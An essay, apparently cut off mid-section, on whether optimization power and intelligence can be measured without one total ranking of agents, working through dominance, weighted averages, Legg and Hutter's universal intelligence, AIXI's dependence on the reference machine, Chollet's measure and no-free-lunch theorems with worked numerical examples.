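# Whether optimization power can be defined without a single intelligence ranking

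## What a measure of optimization has to specify

Optimization power is an agent's capacity to bring about outcomes that rank high by a given goal. The agent can be a person, a company, an animal or a computer program, and the goal can be anything that sorts outcomes into better and worse, such as a won chess game or a warm room. The term appears mostly in writing on artificial intelligence, where it has no settled meaning. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a guide to terms from a research group that studies the theory of agents, uses it only for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring optimization power*, used it to mean how small a target the agent has hit, regardless of how long that took.

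Can we define optimization power without ranking all minds from least to most intelligent, and do the arguments that AI could become dangerous need such a ranking? The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions, and that it therefore makes no sense to call a machine "smarter than humans". If he is right and the arguments do need the ranking, the fear of a superhuman AI rests on a confusion. If they need something weaker, such as an AI that would beat its human opponents in a few fields that matter, Kelly could be right about intelligence without undermining that fear.

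*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but rejects Kelly's conclusion. Playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting. Every major-league center fielder is far better than the post's author at each of these, so we can say who is the better player without a single scale of baseball ability. But the example covers only cases where one player is better at every skill. One of the blog's readers objected that the component skills of a center fielder are well known, while those of intelligence may not be.

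In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. If so, an overall comparison needs a way to weigh one domain against another. They imagine a model made up of a list of task types, a weight for each, and a formula that combines the scores. One such model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different figure. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) uses the term "commensurability" for the assumption they challenge, that all forms of intelligence are comparable along one dimension or a small set of them.

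### Agents, environments and goals

A commuter has to reach an office by nine. The commuter's policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history of actions and observations. For example, the commuter walks to the station and takes the bus if the board shows a delay. The environment, here the transport network with its timetables and breakdowns, is a rule that gives the next observation and reward for every such history. Reward is a numerical score that comes with each observation, such as one point for every morning the commuter is at the desk by nine.

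A preference ordering ranks outcomes from better to worse. The commuter would most like to arrive on time with a seat, then on time standing, then late. That ranking is enough to choose between certain outcomes, but the train has an 80% chance of arriving on time with a seat and a 20% chance of arriving late. The bus always arrives on time and never has a seat. To choose between them, the commuter needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose the numbers are 1 for arriving on time with a seat, 0.9 for arriving on time standing and 0 for arriving late. The train's expected utility, the average over its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8, so the commuter should take the bus, which has an expected utility of 0.9. A second commuter with the same ranking but a utility of 0.5 for standing should take the train.

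In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses the same components under slightly different names. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice point, and each strategy produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. The agent picks a strategy whose lottery has the highest expected utility.

### Orders and scales

A total order ranks any two items against each other, as height does for people. I use the term loosely here to allow ties, which is enough for comparing agents. Mathematicians call a ranking that allows ties between different items a weak order and reserve "total order" for one that doesn't. A partial order leaves some pairs uncompared. Boxes sorted by which fits inside which form a partial order, because a tall narrow box and a short wide one may each be unable to hold the other. The usual partial order between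 agents is dominance, where one agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment considered and better in at least one.

How much information the numbers in a ranking carry depends on their scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order, like race results that list who finished first but not by how much. An interval scale also has equal steps, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Its zero is a convention, though, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so one value can be twice another. Utility is measured on an interval scale. Adding ten to all of the commuter's utilities, or doubling them, changes none of the commuter's choices, so it means nothing to call one outcome twice as good as another.

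Many claims about AI require more than ranks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless it has a linear ordering to plot on the vertical axis. An ordering alone is not enough, because anyone who has only ranks can relabel the axis until the exponential curve becomes a straight line. Measures of optimization have the same limit. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another of Dovetail's pages, starts with only an ordering of the states a system can be in. This is enough to determine whether the system is moving up the ordering, but comparing how strongly two systems do so typically requires a probability measure or a utility function. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that reaches the second best of three outcomes. Intuitively, this is a larger feat if the outcome is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better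 than the worst, but the ranks are the same in both cases.

### Three agents in three environments

Suppose that agents A, B and C act in three environments, each of which scores performance from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average, weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | Average, weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.575 | 0.60 |
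| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.275 |

A beats C in every environment. B beats C in environments 1 and 2 and ties with it in environment 3. Both therefore dominate C, and no choice of weights can put C ahead of either. A does better than B in environments 1 and 3 but worse in environment 2, so dominance does not rank them.

A weighted average does compare them, but the result depends on the weights. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 on environments 1, 2 and 3, A leads by 0.625 to 0.575. If the weights on environments 1 and 2 are swapped, B leads by 0.60 to 0.45. With environment 3 fixed at 1/4, B overtakes A once environment 2's weight exceeds 5/16, or about 31%. Someone who gives environment 2 30% of the weight will therefore rank A higher, while someone who gives it 33% will rank B higher, and the scores provide no basis for choosing between those weights.

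An average also assumes that equal differences between scores represent equal differences in performance. Suppose that the scores in environment 2 only record rank, and an examiner changes B's score there from 0.7 to 0.95, leaving B in first place. Under the same weights that favored A, B's average rises to 0.6375 and overtakes A's. Dominance gives the same result under any regrading that preserves the ranks within each environment. It therefore needs only those ranks, but it can't rank A and B against each other.

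### What goes into a measure

Whoever defines the measure has to choose which environments or outcomes count. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that humans succeed only in a narrow range of environments. Almost all human plans would fail in interstellar space, the deep sea or the center of a star, and a server with a language model on it does just as badly in a desert without a power source. Some sets of outcomes also have no natural boundary. A reader of *Measuring optimization power* complained that a search for the shortest program that does a given job ranges over all possible programs, so a figure that depends on the size of the search space may be a poor measure of how hard the search was.

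A measure of optimization also needs a goal. *Draft introduction to optimization* treats the goal as a parameter supplied by the person measuring, and illustrates this with an imaginary planet where probes roll to the bottom of craters and a rocket carries samples back to Earth. The crater counts as optimizing if the goal is a lower position, and the rocket does if the goal is to have samples safe on Earth. This freedom would let someone watch what a system does, declare that to be the goal, and call the system a superb optimizer. The author raises this problem in the discussion below the post and considers it solved, but it at least means that the goal cannot be determined from the result alone. A measure may also use a family of goals, in which case it needs a rule for combining them.

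A baseline is a description of what would have happened anyway. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* proposes using a reference agent, possibly one that always does nothing, and scoring other agents by how much better or worse they do. For the rocket, *Draft introduction to optimization* considers a baseline in which the samples could be anywhere in the space that contains both planets, and a tighter one that allows only outcomes that release the same amount of energy. The more the baseline assumes about the system, the less surprising the safe arrival is. Bits of optimization also depend on the baseline, because they are calculated from the chance of doing at least as well under it. In the three-agent example, the baseline is implicitly a score of zero. If an idle agent would have scored 0.4 in environment 3, then B and C achieved nothing there.

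Finally, a measure that adds up results across environments or goals must specify how much weight each one gets. Universal intelligence, a measure by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, averages expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every weighting of goals and environments is arbitrary. Their objection applies to the claim that one weighting is correct, but not to a comparison made for a stated purpose, because the purpose determines the weights. For example, an employer whose work is mostly in environment 2 has a good reason to hire B.

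### Skill, resources and situation

People call an agent powerful for different reasons, each of which can hold without the others. The agent may be skilled, meaning that it chooses well among the actions open to it. It may hold resources such as money, energy or computing power. Or it may be in a situation that puts many outcomes within reach of whoever is in it.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals. Another imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now steer the world far better than Einstein can, but nobody would call the idiot more intelligent. A third reader gave the reverse case, a brilliant AI that has sensors and electricity but steers nothing because it cannot act on the outside world. The post distinguishes intelligence from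 optimization power by reserving the word "intelligence" for *efficient* optimization across many domains.

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate and that government gives him authority, and that his reasoning ability has little to do with it. The post seems right that games like Go train people to expect the better reasoner to win, because they give both players the same pieces and rules. But an agent can also set out to gain trust and authority, with more or less skill, so reasoning ability and power are harder to separate over a longer period.

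Varying the components one at a time can separate them. If two agents start in the same position with the same budget, a consistent difference in their results reflects skill. If one agent then does better with a larger budget, the improvement reflects resources. The scores of A, B and C measure skill only if all three entered each environment on equal terms. What counts as a resource depends on the goal, though. A commenter on *Economic definition of intelligence* proposed that something is a resource only if spending it has a real opportunity cost, meaning the agent could have used it for something else it wants. The password is hard to classify because it is a piece of knowledge that works like money.

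*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) scores a state of the world, rather than an agent, by how well an ideal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If a state leads to a single reward, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average is 1/2. If it offers a choice between two such independent rewards, the agent takes the larger and the average rises to 2/3. The scores depend on the distribution from which the reward functions are drawn, as the paper acknowledges.

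Tarsney starts without a particular distribution. In his simplest definition, position P gives at least as much power as position Q if every lottery available at Q is also available at P. Survival usually gives at least as much power as death by this definition, because a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. But most real choices open some options and close others, so the order is partial and can seldom compare two positions. Complete rankings of positions are easy to write down, but Tarsney proves that none can reliably predict which position an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

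In a three-outcome version of the proof, an agent can go to position P or Q. At P, it rules out one outcome of its choice and gets each of the other two with probability 1/2. At Q, it raises one outcome of its choice to probability 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. An easily pleased agent, with utility 1 for two outcomes and 0 for the third, expects utility 1 at P and 4/5 at Q, so it goes to P. A hard-to-please agent, with utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the others, expects 1/2 at P and 3/5 at Q, so it goes to Q. Nobody can say which position agents will tend to seek without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

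## Universal intelligence as a weighted average over environments

Ranking agents A and B required choosing weights for the three environments. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a rule that gives a weight to every environment a computer could simulate. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed each part of it mathematically.

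### The formula

The universal intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the policy can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the complexity of μ in bits. The formula has no separate term for the goal, because the rewards define it. One environment can pay for winning at chess, and another with the same board and moves can pay for losing. The sum therefore runs over goals as well as surroundings.

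When rewards are added up over time, which of two agents scores higher can depend on how long they run. Suppose a hasty agent soon starts getting 0.9 in every cycle, while a patient agent averages 0.2 over 80 cycles of exploration and then gets 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the hasty agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 cycles the patient one leads by about 936 to 900. A discount rate would settle which is better, but someone would have to pick the rate. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. In one of their examples, the agent gets a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k if it has just switched from one action to another. Each environment then determines how much early rewards count. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object that this favors hasty agents, because an environment usually needs a longer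 description if it holds back most of its reward for late cycles.

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long string of coin flips almost always has high complexity because printing it takes a program about as long as the string. The length also depends on the programming language, which is in effect fixed by the reference machine, a universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program).

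Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. If the three environments in the earlier table had shortest programs of one, two and two bits, they would get the weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 that put A ahead of B. No program can be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable. On an intelligence test, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for guessing the simple pattern.

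*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to give simple environments more weight. The argument for this weighting is incomplete in any case, because Occam's razor is a guide to what an agent should expect when it doesn't know which environment it is in. It doesn't follow that success in a simple environment is worth more than success in a complicated one, unless agents mostly encounter simple environments.

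### A total order with AIXI at the top

Once the reference machine is fixed, every policy has a single score, so the scores put all policies in a total order. Legg and Hutter count the ability to compare agents "on a single scale" among the measure's advantages. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the measure as grounds for treating intelligence as a continuum, and so does not define exact thresholds for human-level and superhuman AI.

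Hutter had earlier defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is. AIXI starts by giving each environment a probability proportional to 2^(−K), updates these probabilities as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Its starting probabilities match the weights in the formula, so it gets the highest possible score by construction. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment.

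Legg and Hutter compare some very simple agents near the bottom of the scale. The first records which action has produced the best rewards after each observation. It fails in the environment that rewards switching actions because it doesn't remember its own last action. A second agent with a longer memory succeeds there but fails on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward each cycle, while climbing earns nothing until the ride down, which earns sixteen times as much. A third agent that plans two steps ahead climbs the slide. The measure generally ranks these agents in the order one would hope, but each design extends the one before it, so hardly any choice of weights would reverse that order. The choice of weights matters when each agent does better than the others in some environments.

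IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would get a very high expected reward in the environment that describes chess. But the rules of chess take a fairly long program to write down. If the shortest one had 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to the score. Deep Blue would gain little elsewhere, because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter conclude that even the agent with the simple table has higher universal intelligence than Deep Blue. That seems right for a measure of generality, but it means an agent can have a low score and still beat every human at a particular complicated task.

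Humans would not obviously score near the top under this formula. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialized for information from human senses, and wonder whether some learning algorithms might match people's scores.

### Attempts to compute the score

The exact score cannot be computed because K is uncomputable and the list of environments is infinite. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimated it by sampling. They generated random bits until these formed a complete program, ran the program as an environment, and recorded how much reward the agent got. Each additional bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so the sampling already weights the environments. An agent's average reward over the sample is its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

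"An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure" uses BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, as its reference machine, and adds an instruction that writes a random symbol. The test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 computing steps in a cycle. It replaces the limit on total reward with trials of fixed length, with each reward between −100 and 100. The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

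The researchers tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs per test. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the order from worst to best was, as they had expected, a random agent, one that only tracked the average reward of each action, three variants of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns how valuable each action is in each situation, and MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials, the other agents kept their order but MC-AIXI ranked lower, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The length of the trial can therefore change the ranking even when the reference machine stays the same.

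Legg and Veness also made small changes to the machine, giving its tape 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5 and swapping the order in which the program wrote rewards and observations. The results were qualitatively the same. This is some evidence that the ranking does not depend on small details of the machine, but all of these machines were versions of BF, and Legg and Veness say they had tried no other kind.

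Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had more basic complaints about the formula. They estimated that roughly the 16 simplest environments could carry about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for all the rest, "where more interesting things might happen". A genius who is bad at simple things would therefore score poorly. Many simple environments, such as one that always gives the same reward, also reveal nothing about the agent.

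Their alternative keeps only environments in which the agent's actions can always affect its rewards and a random agent has an expected total reward of zero. It replaces K with a complexity measure equal to the length of the environment's program plus the logarithm of its longest response time. The test starts with very simple environments and very short time slots. It raises the complexity when the agent earns positive rewards, lowers it when the rewards are negative, and gradually allows more time. They call it an anytime test because an examiner can stop at any point and get an estimate.

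The size of each change in complexity depends on the size of the reward. This prevents an agent from cheating by scoring nearly 1 on an easy environment, narrowly failing the next one to get sent back, and repeating this indefinitely. An adaptive test reaches difficult environments much sooner than random sampling would, but it abandons the original weights, so its designers have to decide how fast the difficulty should rise and how much speed should matter.

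In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified, non-adaptive version of the test to 20 people from a university department and to a Q-learning agent. Each test had seven environments, each with three to nine cells connected by randomly generated moves. Two objects called Good and Evil moved through the cells in fixed, repeating patterns, leaving positive and negative rewards behind. The people saw colored squares and neutral symbols and had to work out which object was which. They had 20 moves in the smallest environment and 80 in the largest.

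On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant (P = .506). A small difference could easily go undetected with 20 people, but anyone who thinks people are far more intelligent than Q-learning would expect a large one. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not regard Q-learning as very intelligent and concluded that the test was probably not general enough. They had also tuned Q-learning beforehand by trying 400 combinations of settings on environments of this kind.

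Legg and Veness suspected that random patterns on small boards suit algorithms. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attributed the result to the distribution of environments, which favors very simple patterns and leaves no room for rich interaction or for knowledge that accumulates across tasks. The experiment is weak evidence about the full definition, because seven small boards represent all computable environments poorly. But the definition itself favors simple patterns, so a larger sample would not remove that emphasis.

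### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

Kolmogorov complexity has a property called invariance. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program, so switching machines raises the complexity of an environment by at most the length of that program. A fixed number of bits hardly matters for questions about very long strings. But in the formula for universal intelligence, complexity is in the exponent of each environment's weight, so a ten-bit translation program can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

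Switching to a machine on which environment 2, instead of environment 1, has the one-bit program is enough to reverse the order of A and B. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change the order of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be without such a restriction. Their version of the measure discounts future rewards so that a reward of 1 in every cycle totals 1. AIXI, built for some ordinary reference machine, takes a particular first action. One can construct an environment in which that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable, and its program is short.

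Next, choose a small positive number ε. Give the new environment a weight of 1 − ε and multiply all the old weights by ε. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so the new weights are as legitimate as the old ones. AIXI gets nothing in the new environment and at most 1 in the others, so its score is at most

(1 − ε) × 0 + ε × 1 = ε.

Any policy with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε, whatever it does afterward. If ε is 1/128, AIXI scores less than 0.01, and an agent that makes a lucky first move and then does nothing scores more than 0.99. No policy falls between these scores, so almost the whole score depends on the first move. A version of AIXI built for the new weights would avoid the trap, but the example shows that no single agent is the most intelligent on every machine.

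The second construction changes AIXI's prior, which is the set of weights it assigns to environments. For any computable policy, such as "always do nothing", there is an environment that behaves just like the ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows that policy, but gives 0 reward forever once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter call a prior that favors this environment dogmatic, because AIXI keeps following the policy, however arbitrary, to avoid losing all future reward.

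Suppose the threatening environment has a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary ones together have a weight of ε/2. Their relative probabilities are then 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Disobeying earns 0 if the threat is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI will therefore obey as long as it expects obeying to earn more than ε. It also never learns that the threat is empty while it obeys, because the threatening environment and the ordinary ones produce the same observations until it disobeys. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic AIXI could stick with a policy that is right only a third of the time, although random guessing would be right half the time.

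AIXI has the highest score on the machine it was built for. For any computable policy, a suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI imitate that policy for so long that discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible, so the policy must score almost as high as AIXI. Therefore, for any margin, however small, there is a machine on which "do nothing" scores within that margin of the maximum. Discarding the weights and comparing policies by dominance would not help, because no policy dominates another over all computable environments.

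### Can a better machine solve the problem?

Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but excluding them would require a definition of a natural machine, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to derive one by letting universal computers randomly emulate each other, since unnatural computers should be hard to emulate and so should come up rarely. If the process settled into stable long-run probabilities, they would provide weights that didn't depend on a choice of machine. Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists over all computers, and argued that other attempts to remove the dependence entirely should fail too. Restricting the process to a suitable class of computers may help, but then someone has to choose the class. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes from Leike and Hutter's examples that any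 such class must not allow arbitrary weights on machines or on mixtures of environments.

Another proposal is to accept only machines with a short translation to and from some reference machine. This would not exclude all rigged weights, because the trap for AIXI needs only short translations. Multiplying the old weights by 1/128 is equivalent to adding seven bits to every old program, so a seven-bit translation is enough in one direction. In the other direction, the translation has to describe little more than the old machine, the trap and one action. Dogmatic priors can also have short translations. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, running the old machine on the dogmatic one takes about −log₂ ε extra bits, and the length of the reverse translation depends mainly on the complexity of the old machine and the favored policy. A policy of doing nothing is very simple. Bringing its score very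 close to the maximum may require a very small ε, and hence a longer translation, so a strict limit would exclude some of the worst cases. The limit would still depend on the choice of reference machine.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow negative rewards and pair every environment with a mirror image in which all rewards have the opposite sign. They require a machine that gives both members of each pair the same complexity. An agent that ignores rewards behaves identically in both, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other, and its score is exactly 0. An agent that does nothing therefore cannot rank near the top merely because of the choice of machine. The sign bit in Legg and Veness's test works the same way.

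But AIXI can still score badly when the weights are symmetric. Suppose that AIXI does one thing after a first reward of 0.1 and something else after a first reward of −0.1. In one environment, the first reward is 0.1, AIXI's usual response then leads to a further total of −0.9, and any other response leads to 0.9. AIXI ends up with −0.8. In the mirror image, the first reward is −0.1, and the only response that leads to a further 0.9 is the one AIXI makes after a positive reward. AIXI does something else and ends up with −1. If symmetric weights give each of these two environments 0.495 and all others a total of 0.01, AIXI's score is about −0.88 at best. Alexander and Hutter also prove that any universal machine can be made symmetric, so a great many machines still meet the symmetry requirement.

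Legg and Hutter suggested letting agents train on sample environments before the test. Legg and Veness think that with such training AIXI would do well on any machine. Training would help with the first trap, since an AIXI that fell into it during practice could learn to make a different first move. It would do less for a dogmatic AIXI that avoids new actions because it expects them to turn out badly. Training also changes the measure, because the score depends on how much practice the agents get.

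Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the reference machine could be an advantage, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. A machine on which chess-like environments have short programs would give a measure of chess intelligence. Legg and Veness likewise imagine a machine that resembles the real world so closely that each challenge is weighted by its actual likelihood. This is the most convincing defense, but it means the weights no longer come from the mathematics. Someone who knows which problems an agent will face can use that knowledge directly, as the employer who hires B does. The result is still a total order, but it ranks agents for a particular kind of world.

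### Computing cost and learning speed

The formula places no limit on how much computing an agent may do. A table of precomputed answers gets the same score as a clever algorithm that behaves the same way. Legg and Hutter defend this on the grounds that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it takes. A rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They treat intelligence per unit of computing as a separate and important quantity.

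Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that ignoring time makes intelligence look easier to build than it is, since an exhaustive search might then count as intelligent. Their objection matters for optimization power because the score doesn't separate an agent's skill from the advantage of running on a far larger computer.

Several approaches take resource use into account. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes, Hutter's AIXItl, a bounded relative of AIXI, limits both the length of the candidate programs and their computing time per cycle. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) considers energy instead. It replaces the uncomputable sum with a finite list of tasks, each weighted by difficulty, so that the score depends on the hardware as well as the algorithm. This makes the score practical to compute, but the tasks and weights must be chosen by hand.

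In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. He includes knowledge and experience because a developer can produce skill at almost any fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, so a high level of skill reveals little about the system's own ability to learn.

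For each task, Chollet's formula essentially divides the difficulty of generalizing from the training to the task by the sum of the relevant built-in knowledge and experience. It then takes a weighted average over a set of tasks. Suppose two programs with negligible built-in knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 10 practice games and the other after 10,000. If every game is equally informative, the faster learner scores about 1,000 times as high on that task. Legg and Hutter's measure also favors fast learners, because they start collecting rewards sooner, but it doesn't lower an agent's score for what it already knew.

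Chollet's measure also depends on a choice of weights. Someone has to specify the set of tasks, the value of each one and the level of skill that counts as success. Chollet also defines difficulty, built-in knowledge and experience in terms of program length, which depends on the choice of reference machine. He accepts much of this and proposes comparing systems only over a stated range of tasks, and preferably only when the systems have similar built-in knowledge. His test, a set of visual puzzles called ARC, assumes only basic concepts such as objects and counting, and gives a few worked examples of each rule.

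Even with all these choices made, Chollet's measure does not rank systems by optimization power. A chess program with an enormous library of stored positions may beat every human and still score low, because its skill came from the library. The source of that skill does not change how hard the program is to beat. Chollet's measure is more informative about how quickly a system could become good at something new.

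## Ranking agents without weights

Universal intelligence ranks all policies, but only after someone chooses a reference machine, which sets the weights. Dominance needs no weights. In the three-agent example, it ranked A and B above C but did not rank A and B against each other. Over all computable environments, however, it ranks no policy above any other.

### Why no policy dominates another

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. To see why, suppose a policy Q dominates a policy P.

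1. Q earns more than P in at least one environment, so the two must act differently at some point there. Take the first history at which they do. Until then, both have taken the same actions and received the same observations and rewards.
2. Build a new environment that replays the observations and rewards of that history. If the agent then takes P's next action, it gets a reward of 1 in every later cycle. If it does anything else, it gets 0 in every later cycle.
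3. Both policies reach this fork with equal rewards. P then collects everything that is left, and Q gets nothing.
4. Q therefore does worse than P in the new environment, so it doesn't dominate P after all.

For example, let P always press the left button, while Q presses left twice and then always right. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, and the replayed history gives no reward in the first two cycles. If the environment then rewards the left button, P gets 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/4 and Q gets 0. If it rewards the right button instead, Q gets 1/4 and P gets 0. The argument only requires that the agents' actions diverge early enough for later rewards to still count.

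The new environment is computable even if P is not, because its program needs only a finite history and one action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) extends the proof to policies that act at random. If P presses left at the fork with probability 0.6 and Q with probability 0.5, an environment that rewards left gives P 60% of the remaining reward on average and Q 50%.

Hutter showed in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that AIXI and policies built like it are Pareto optimal in any class of environments. Over all computable environments, a program that does nothing is also Pareto optimal, so the property doesn't count in AIXI's favor there.

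Discarding strange or complicated environments doesn't help much. The environment in the proof needs only a few internal states, one for each step of the replay and one for each ending. Leike and Hutter point out that it is a finite-state partially observable Markov decision process, which means it has finitely many states and the agent may not know which one it is in. If we kept only environments of this kind, there would still be no policy that dominates another. A weighted average could give the environment in the proof a tiny weight, but a single unfavorable environment is enough to prevent one policy from dominating another.

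### No free lunch

A better-known set of results also seems to show that no method is better than any other. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) considers algorithms that search for a good point in a finite set. Each algorithm picks a point, learns its value, and uses the values seen so far to pick a point it hasn't visited yet. Averaged over all possible assignments of values to points, every algorithm performs equally well after the same number of picks, however one scores the values it finds.

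Suppose each of three boxes either holds a coin or is empty, which gives eight arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and wants to find at least one coin. One searcher always opens boxes 1 and 2, and fails in the two arrangements where both are empty. Another opens box 1, then opens box 2 if box 1 held a coin and box 3 if it was empty. This searcher also fails in two arrangements, those where boxes 1 and 3 are empty. Choosing the second box based on the first doesn't help because, whatever the first box contains, each unopened box holds a coin in exactly half of the remaining arrangements.

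Wolpert and Macready average over a finite set of problems with equal weights, and conclude that all algorithms tie. Leike and Hutter take no average, allow infinitely many environments, and conclude only that no policy dominates another. A no-free-lunch result also rules out dominance among the algorithms it covers, since an algorithm that did at least as well on every problem and better on one would have a higher average. But a lack of dominance doesn't imply a tie. No policy dominates another over all computable environments, yet their universal intelligence differs because the weights are unequal. Mistakes also do less harm in search than in the environments in Leike and Hutter's proof, because a bad pick wastes a turn but doesn't change the values of the other points.

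The equal averages depend on the set of problems. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes a sharpened version of the theorem, in which all algorithms tie if and only if every problem in the set is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the values among the points of any problem in it gives another problem in the set. Suppose we know that exactly two boxes hold coins, either 1 and 2 or 2 and 3. Shuffling could put the coins in 1 and 3, which isn't in the set, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a tie. A searcher with one try should open box 2, which always holds a coin. Igel and Toussaint report that sets of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation.

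Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that the equal weights were never meant to describe the world. An algorithm does well if it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on, and knowing only that these problems have some structure doesn't tell us which algorithm to use. His example is cross-validation, in which a scientist tests several methods on data held back from them and chooses the one that predicts best. Choosing the one that predicts worst does just as well on an equal-weight average. No scientist would do that, but Wolpert notes that nobody has written down the assumption about the world that justifies the usual choice. People can therefore be right to prefer one method to another without being able to state the weights behind their preference.

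Two algorithms with equal averages can still suit different people. Wolpert and Macready consider the possibility that one algorithm beats another by a wide margin on a few problems and loses narrowly on many. If the first algorithm wins by 3 on one problem and loses by 1 on three others, the averages are equal. Someone who counts wins will prefer the second, while someone who wants to avoid the largest shortfall will prefer the first.

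### Dominance in a restricted class

Dominance can rank more agents when every mistake can be undone. In a Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The process is ergodic if the agent can always get back to any state, so no action permanently shuts it out of future rewards.

Suppose an agent makes 100 pulls, choosing between two levers each time. In one environment only the left lever gives a reward, and in another only the right one does, always 1 per pull. Both environments are ergodic, because no pull affects later rewards. The third environment is a trap, because a single pull of the right lever ends all rewards permanently. Its left lever gives nothing on the first pull and 1 on every later pull.

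| Policy | Left lever pays | Right lever pays | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull left | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| Start left, switch after a pull that doesn't pay | 100 | 99 | 0 |
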